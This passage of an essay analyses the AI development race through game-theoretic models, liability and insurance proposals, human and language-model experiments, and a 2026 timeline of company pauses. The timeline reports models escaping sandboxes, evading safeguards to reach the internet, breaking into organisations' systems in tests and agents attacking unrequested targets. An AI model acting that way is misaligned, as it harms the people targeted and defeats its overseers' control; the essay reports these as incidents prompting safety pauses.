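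The models by Fudenberg and Koh are closer to the standoff in this respect, because a rival may respond to a stop by stopping too, or may catch up and then slow to the pace of safety research. Tan discusses a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He reconciles the two results by saying that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. But whether a rival can still respond matters more. A race that has gone on for years can still fit the RAND model as long as neither side is about to deploy.

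*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Even a small effect can change the decision. In the game at the start of this section, suppose the rival is 60 percent likely to race whatever the developer does. Racing is then worth 83.8 and holding back 82.2. If the rival is instead 70 percent likely to race if the developer races and 50 percent likely if it holds back, racing is worth 82.9 and holding back 85.2.

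In Tan's model, monitoring can delay deployment early in a race but hasten it near the end. If monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, Tan expects the leader to ignore the lower threshold of 12.5 and wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself, at 37.5. But he warns that a state that sees its rival close to deploying may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation only if the players are patient, the game never ends and everyone can see what the others do. He argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. They are too strict, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can pace each other without punishing past conduct, and even when they see each other's progress late.

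### Speed against safety

So far, developers have chosen between two courses of action, but in practice they can also choose how careful to be while they race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), an early paper that later work often builds on. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up, in which safety precautions slow each team down and only the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The teams also differ in "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory is for them compared with a disaster.

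Suppose a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and its safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. The leading team is ahead by 0.2 in capability. If its rival regards losing as no better than a disaster, the rival will drop all precautions to win, so the leader can win only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower, which means at least an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the rival values a safe loss half as much as a safe win, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 and still win. The rival would have to cut its own level to 0.2 to win, and it values a 20 percent chance of a safe win no more than a 40 percent chance of a safe loss.

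In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Below a critical number of firms, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI, but above it, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

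A simplified example, which is not their model, shows how this can happen. The share of resources that a developer devotes to speed is also the chance that its system causes a catastrophe if it wins. Its chance of winning is proportional to the square of that share. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs every developer 2. In equilibrium:

| Developers | Share for speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected value if one wins | Expected value if a rival wins |
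|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.08 | −0.62 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | −0.67 |
| 6 | 36% | −0.07 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 38% | −0.13 | −0.75 |

With six developers, even the winner expects a net loss. Each still races because it would lose ten times as much if a rival won. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of developers because a developer's precautions matter only if it wins, which happens half the time with two equal developers and a tenth of the time with ten.

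This could explain why the head of an AI company might warn of disaster and still spend billions trying to develop the technology first. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, they also think companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company's public support for regulation is therefore little evidence of how much it would give up for safety if it had to act alone.

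One developer may be able to slow the others by committing to spend less on speed. In the example with two developers, if one binds itself to spend 20 percent on speed instead of 25, its rival's best response is to spend 22 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 25 to 21 percent. The first developer's average payoff improves from −0.13 to −0.06, and its rival's improves to about zero. Because the rival gains more, each would rather let the other go first. The commitment must be binding, because once the rival has slowed, the first developer would do better to return to about 23 percent.

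Limits on resources are less reliable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AI safer when there are few firms, because each can then invest more in safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power might therefore raise the risk in a small market, even as it delays AGI. The economists see more promise in reducing the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, or in a cautious public project that encourages private developers to be more careful. Choosing among these policies would require knowing which side of the critical number the AI industry is on, which nobody has measured.

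### The most reckless developer sets the standard

A developer's precautions may matter less still if a rival's weaker system can cause a catastrophe without winning the race. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that every developer chooses how powerful to make its technology and brings a product to market. A catastrophe occurs if any product passes an unknown danger threshold, so the least restrained developer determines the risk. Otherwise, the developers compete for a prize, which more powerful products are more likely to win.

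Any developer that is more careful than the least careful one can loosen its restrictions without adding to the risk. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. The developer that values the prize most, relative to its fear of catastrophe, determines which levels can last, because it is the first to gain by loosening its restrictions further.

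Suppose the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the relevant range, and a product 10 percent more powerful than its one rival wins 57 percent of contests. If both developers consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as the prize is good, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent. If one of them considers it only twice as bad, the risk is 23 percent. The more cautious developer accepts the higher risk because it cannot lower it alone.

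Polborn uses the Manhattan Project as an example. Its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, but later agreed to continue if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million. In Polborn's model, setting such a strict limit doesn't protect anyone if a rival would accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

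Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium alongside the safest one, because a single developer gains nothing by imposing restrictions if everyone else imposes none. Polborn notes that this coordination failure disappears if the developers choose one after another and can see the earlier choices.

He also finds that two developers are the worst case, and that more of them would be safer, whereas in the 2026 paper of which he is a co-author more firms mean more risk. His formula suggests one reason, which is that the effect of extra rivals depends on what developers fear. In the table, a prize of 0.1 means that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good, and a prize of 10 means the reverse:

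| Developers | Risk if the prize is 0.1 | Risk if the prize is 0.1 and a small lead is nearly decisive | Risk if the prize is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% | 56% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% | 61% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% | 62% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% | 57% |

In the middle column, a product that is 10 percent more powerful wins 95 percent of contests against one rival. The risk is high in this case even though everyone fears a catastrophe far more than they want the prize.

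Developers that fear the catastrophe for its own sake take fewer risks when they have more rivals, because a small improvement is less likely to win the prize while their own death would be just as bad. Adding a third developer has the opposite effect on those that fear mainly for their profits. They become more reckless because they have less to lose when they share the market with more rivals. More firms lengthened the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model for the same reason, since the firms there care only about profits.

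The two papers also make different assumptions about whose carelessness matters. In Polborn's 2025 model, a reckless developer can cause a catastrophe even if it would have lost the contest, so holding back the most reckless developer always helps. Real AI companies could fit this assumption or not. A system that escapes during testing is dangerous whether or not its developer is leading, but if a system must reach an unprecedented level of capability to be dangerous, the risk comes mainly from the first developer to get there.

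### When the rivals are unequal

A developer with a large lead can hold back and still win, but one far behind has little chance unless it takes risks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study this difference in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's choice, and is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1. In the case below, a safe loss is worth 0 and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

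They find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Their formulas give the following ranges of C for three sizes of lead, when small differences in capability matter a lot:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
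|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Equal rivals depend most on trust. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, they may both pause or both race. With an 88 percent leader, a catastrophe that bad makes both pause, even if they don't trust each other. If it is only twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower then wins 38 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, instead of the 15 percent if both raced.

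In this model, a severe enough shared catastrophe can deter a state even if its rival races, because a paused state may still win. This was impossible in the game at the start of this section. When the two states are equal, a state that pauses against a racing rival wins 18 percent of the time, and its restraint lowers the risk from 15 to 12.3 percent. That reduction matters to the state if C is large enough.

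The result therefore depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt, but in their formulas a paused state still competes at a disadvantage, like a developer that works more slowly and carefully. If pausing left a state with no chance of winning, its pause could not lower the risk from a racing rival, and it would not pause alone at any value of C.

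A smaller prize for the winner also favours restraint. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, equal rivals can pause together once C exceeds 0.8, rather than 1.6. Greater uncertainty about who will win also helps. If the paper's measure of that uncertainty doubles, equal rivals pause without trust once C exceeds 2.2, rather than 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because researchers, governments and the public increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern but can't be converted into the specific values of C that the model requires. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

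### Can liability turn a shared loss into a private one?

In the game at the start of this section, a penalty of just over 96 was enough to make restraint the best choice in every case. But the penalty was due after a catastrophe that left both developers with nothing. A company without other assets could not pay it, and no court could collect it if the catastrophe had killed everyone. A developer that knows this has no reason to fear the penalty.

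Tan therefore proposes that, before deployment, developers place money with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond, a security whose holder loses money if a specified event occurs. A developer would forfeit the money if it deployed a system without independent safety certification, whether or not the system later caused harm. The penalty is private, so it does not cancel out when the developer compares leading with following.

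His formula requires a deposit of 2D to raise the deployment threshold to the level that is best for both states. In the example, where D is 100, the deposit is 200. He concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. But the formula assumes the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 20 percent. Under his proposal, a developer without certification loses it for certain, so a deposit of 40 would be enough. Even that fraction would be unaffordable for a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, but smaller deposits still help. In the example, a deposit of 10 that is certain to be forfeited would double the threshold from 12.5 to 25.

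Under the proposal, safety also depends mostly on the certifier. A developer with a certificate risks no deposit, so a mistaken certificate removes the deterrent when it is needed. Tan adds that a developer might give up a large deposit in exchange for complete dominance.

He therefore recommends combining liability with a windfall clause, an agreement by the winner to share its gains. Under his formula, with the numbers used above and D at 100, giving the follower 40 percent of the value would raise the threshold to 62.5 without any deposit. The required share stays below half however bad the catastrophe is. The payment is due after a success, when courts still exist, but a winner as dominant as the one in his model could refuse to pay.

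Another possibility is to charge developers for near misses, meaning accidents that people survive but that might have become catastrophes. Suppose that when both developers race, there is a 30 percent chance of a near miss in addition to the 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Damages of 32 for each racing developer would deter as much as the penalty of 96, because each would expect to pay 9.6. If the chance of a near miss were only 5 percent, each would have to owe 192, which is more than the 100 it earns. Damages for near misses can therefore replace liability for the catastrophe only if near misses are common enough.

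For penalties on limited disasters to deter existential ones, both must also come from the same kind of failure. Tan argues that they do, since both result from misaligned AI. This is plausible if a system misbehaves at every level of capability, but the argument fails if the system behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control, because there may then be no near miss to punish. Large damages also give companies a reason to conceal small accidents, which are the ones others could learn from.

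Insurance could spread the cost of rare accidents over time. If an insurer covered the damages of 32 and knew which developers were racing, a fair premium for those developers would be 9.6, just enough to remove the advantage of racing. A flat premium would not remove that advantage, because developers would pay it whether or not they raced. So the insurer must be able to inspect developers and judge how dangerous their conduct is. The insurer also has no reason to charge for a catastrophe after which nobody could make a claim.

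Companies already neglect the risks in that gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that they neglect the longer-term research that catastrophic risks require. Ordinary insurance would therefore add most where companies already have commercial reasons to be careful, unless the law made insurers or developers pay for dangerous conduct before any disaster.

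Courts also cannot reach every developer, though they may not need to. Suppose one of the two developers faces an enforceable penalty large enough to make it hold back whatever its rival does, and its foreign rival faces none. At a shared risk of 20 percent, a penalty above 96 is enough, and the rival then prefers to hold back too because racing alone would be worth only 89.6. At a shared risk of 5 percent, the penalty must exceed 456, because the liable developer would expect to pay only a fortieth of it if both raced. The foreign rival now races, because racing alone is worth 106.4. The liable developer is left with 83.6 and the same 5 percent risk of catastrophe as if it had raced too.

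## Do people hold back in experimental races?

No published race experiment appears to have varied whether a catastrophe strikes everyone or only the careless player, or to have varied when it might come. The closest evidence comes from an online AI race in which only the winner could suffer a setback, and from climate experiments in which everyone could lose but nobody was racing.

### A race with a private setback

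In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

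The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Participants also received £2 for taking part, and their total bonus could not exceed £5.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between versions of the experiment. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who came second faced no such risk, however unsafe their choices.

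The table gives the share of unsafe choices from the second round onward, and what three ways of playing are worth on average in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points if both always play safe | Points if both always play unsafe | Points for one unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
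| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often in the 90 percent version than in the 60 percent version. They found no difference, even though, at participants' average rates of unsafe play, a winner's chance of a setback was 51 percent in the 90 percent version and 33 percent in the other.

One reason may be that, at every level of risk, a player gains by making a single unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe. That one move is enough to win, and even at the highest risk the player earns 99 points instead of 59. But this doesn't explain why people played unsafe more than half the time, since two players who always play unsafe earn only 7 points each when the risk is 90 percent.

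The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Unsafe play was about eight percentage points higher there. That difference is barely significant (p = 0.049) and loses significance after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the participants at 10 percent risk and 23 percent at 60 percent risk.

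### What made participants play unsafe?

People who chose riskier gambles in a separate task did not play more unsafely in the race. The rival's previous move was a better predictor. In a simple version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 70 percent.

Part of this effect may reflect pairs that were aggressive throughout rather than people reacting to each other. The effect shrank when Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play. In that analysis, if a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe next to 57 percent. This result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

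The first round mattered less. Considered alone, an unsafe first choice multiplied the odds of unsafe play in later rounds by 1.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. Adjusting for both players' previous moves and their positions in the race reduced the factor to 1.2, which was only marginally significant.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to play unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 57 percent (p = 0.048). Without adjusting for the first move, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.11). If the player had just played unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were further ahead playing unsafe more often.

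A fear of falling behind could still have affected players without showing up in these data. Players usually got ahead by playing unsafe, so those in the lead tended to be people who were already more willing to take risks. To separate the fear of falling behind from this willingness, an experiment would have to give some players a head start at random. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the results as exploratory.

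The finding about the rival's last move is the most useful for AI companies because it gives some support to the claim in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

However, the setback is private, so a player can escape it by losing, which would offer no protection in a shared catastrophe. When the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays unsafe, a player who plays safe once and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind. That player earns 16.6 points in nine rounds and faces no setback, whereas matching the rival from the start is worth 6.8 points.

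The uncertain end of the race is not a catastrophe either, because the loser keeps what they have earned. The players' actions also don't affect how soon the end is likely to come, so the experiment does not test how people behave when their own progress may bring it closer.

### When everyone can lose

Climate researchers have studied shared losses for longer. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether a group will reach a common target when everyone suffers if it fails. Six players each start with 40 units of money and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they lose it all with a probability they know in advance.

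Half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent, according to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a study that repeated the game with AI models. This is roughly what we would expect if players acted in their own interests. A player who contributes an equal share of the target pays 20 units and keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If the group fails, a player who contributed nothing keeps an average of 36 units when the risk is 10 percent, but only 4 when it is 90 percent.

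Half the groups at high risk failed to reach the target, although success would have left each player much better off. Trust matters because contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. Nobody gains by paying toward the target if the others won't contribute enough to reach it.

Risk made a large difference in this game and a small one in the AI race. This does not show that people respond more to a shared risk than to a private one, because the games also differ in group size, in the rewards and in whether anyone can win a prize by getting ahead. A fair comparison would run the same race twice, with a setback for the winner in one version and for both players in the other.

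The players also know when the danger comes. They learn after the tenth round whether they have lost their money, and until then they can make up for early selfishness. A developer that may cause a catastrophe at any moment has no such deadline.

### Why an unknown threshold is worse than unknown damage

Developers of AI don't know how much capability is too much. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what this kind of ignorance does to cooperation. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group's chips fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. (A separate €20, which students could not spend on chips, ensured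 that nobody ended up owing money.)

In one version, everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computerized wheel picked it at random from a known range after the students had decided. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

| Threshold | What the ten groups achieved | Students who contributed what they had pledged |
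|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 avoided it for certain, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 reduced the risk to 93% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, although the range had widened by only five chips at each end. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that it would break down there. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip within that range lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a student who would lose €15. In a range of 20 chips, it lowers the risk by only 5 points, worth €0.75, so the student does better by keeping the money.

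The chip is still well worth buying for the group, because it saves ten people €0.75 each. If all ten students bought 16 chips each, they would reach 160, the top of the range from 140 to 160, and each would go home with €32. If nobody bought any, each would go home with €16. But any student who expects the others to buy 16 can gain by buying only the ten cheap ones. That saves €5.70 and adds a 30 percent risk of losing €15, which costs €4.50 on average.

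Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If the threshold is exactly 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the chip that reaches the threshold still prevents an average loss of €15. It is therefore as valuable as before to anyone who cares about the average. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports an earlier experiment by the same two economists, in which cooperation also survived uncertainty about the damage but collapsed under uncertainty about the threshold.

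Cooperation is still possible with a wide range if the potential loss is large enough. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, cooperation can hold if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which here is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. If each student stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the limit would be 105 chips, which is wider than the range from 100 to 200.

Whether an AI developer holds back therefore depends on how much it would lose in a catastrophe compared with what it would give up by showing a little more restraint. A company that values its future profits highly could hold back despite great uncertainty about the threshold. But unlike the students, whose every chip counted toward the group's total, a company may achieve nothing by holding back while a rival keeps going.

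### AI models as players

Some researchers now run these games with AI models. Huynh and colleagues had six copies of the same model play the game with the 120-unit target at eleven levels of risk. Four of the five models they tested contributed about 20 out of 40 units at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which only cost them money.

The instructions made a large difference. In one version, the researchers removed words such as "disaster" and told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. The average contributions were:

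| Model | No risk, original instructions | No risk, told to maximise own payoff | 10% risk, told to maximise own payoff | 90% risk, told to maximise own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

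Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Three of the models, including Luna, could usually tell which choice paid more when the researchers asked them separately, but under the original instructions they contributed about the same anyway. Using such models as stand-ins for people would suggest that the size of a shared risk hardly matters, the opposite of what happened in the human groups.

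In groups of different models, a single member could cause the group to miss the target. Six copies of Gemini reached the target every time, but when one copy of Qwen replaced a copy of Gemini, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups that had already contributed more than necessary could still reach the target without Qwen's last contribution.

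Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens if players copy whoever earns more. The catastrophe strikes everyone in a group alike, so the player who contributes least always does best relative to the others, whether or not the group succeeds. In a population of six, copying therefore favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90 percent, groups reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if the model filling the group was chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, copying favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share. The threat of a shared loss may therefore do little to restrain companies if investors reward them for outperforming a few close rivals.

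*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants in the race with a private setback. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. People also varied more than repeated runs of a single model did.

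A low rate may reflect a model's poor understanding of the game rather than caution. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven, understood the game. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. These experiments are better evidence of how AI agents might behave if companies let them make such decisions than of how company leaders would behave.

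### How much carries over to companies?

The 56 percent rate of unsafe play provides almost no evidence about AI companies. It depends on payoffs that the experimenters chose, and the participants were risking a few pounds on decisions they had two minutes to make. They faced no pressure from investors or regulators. They also had no wider reason to be careful, because nobody outside the game could be harmed.

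Barrett and Dannenberg's result should generalize better, because it comes from comparing groups with the same stakes and theory predicted where cooperation would break down. If every amount in the game were a million times larger, the limit would still be 15.8 chips for players who care only about their average payoff. But real decision-makers may become more cautious when they can lose a fortune, or less cautious when the money belongs to shareholders.

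The students had one advantage over AI companies in cooperating, which was that they all knew the range in which the threshold lay. AI companies disagree about where the danger begins and whether there is any. But the students acted only once and could not respond to what the others did, whereas companies can, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The collapse of cooperation among the students may therefore overstate how hard it is for a few companies to cooperate when they can clearly see what the others are doing.

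The broken pledges are harder to dismiss. When the range was widest, most students gave less than they had promised shortly before, even though the others would see what they did. A company that promises to slow down has a longer relationship with its rivals and a reputation to protect, but it also has far more to gain by breaking its promise.

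## Have AI companies held back?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that they would slow down if others did. By December, Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, had each interrupted some of their most advanced work without waiting for anyone else. Most of these interruptions followed an incident, and those of known length lasted weeks.

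Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its formal commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic revised the policy in February, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

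Anthropic had loosened its safety policy before. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025, it released a model under third-level protections without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

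### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for deployment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had earlier escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing.

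Anthropic had a similar pause. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said it would resume only after adding safeguards. *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (BFM.ru, 2026) quotes experts who doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time. By 30 November, OpenAI was referring to the pause in the past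 tense.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. Shelving a release protects the public from that model but doesn't stop the company from developing more capable models internally. The measurements OpenAI published in November already included GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

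### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. The essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei uses that phrase to mean developing capability at a rate that lets safety work keep up. He wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned group could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

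His plan has three steps, and only the last two depend on rivals. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do even if other companies did not. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

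Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His view is close to Bostrom's case for developing quickly and pausing late, and under either approach a developer could miss the right moment to pause.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports, and he supported access for independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, also responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more sceptical. He agreed that competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that the man calling for a slower race was in the lead and about to list his company on the stock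 market.

### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not progressed enough by January.

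Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It also held back the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another during testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue, which makes up for part of the delay. Sales were unaffected, and Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November.

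Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and does not apply to safety research. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

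A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI announced no new pause. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

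| Date and company | What stopped, and for how long | What continued | Did an incident come first? | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Nothing | All development | No | Yes |
| February, Anthropic | Nothing; it weakened its pledge to pause | All development | No | Yes, on having a lead |
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment, two weeks; largest run, until 28 August | Other development | Yes | No |
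| August, Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, several weeks | Other training | Yes | No |
| September, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, until it had better safeguards | Work on other models | Yes | No |
| September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, with no new date | Development of later models | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No |
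| November, Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, at least six weeks | Smaller research projects and sales | Not according to Anthropic | No |
| November, Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, 14 days | Safety research with that model | No | No |

### How much restraint is this?

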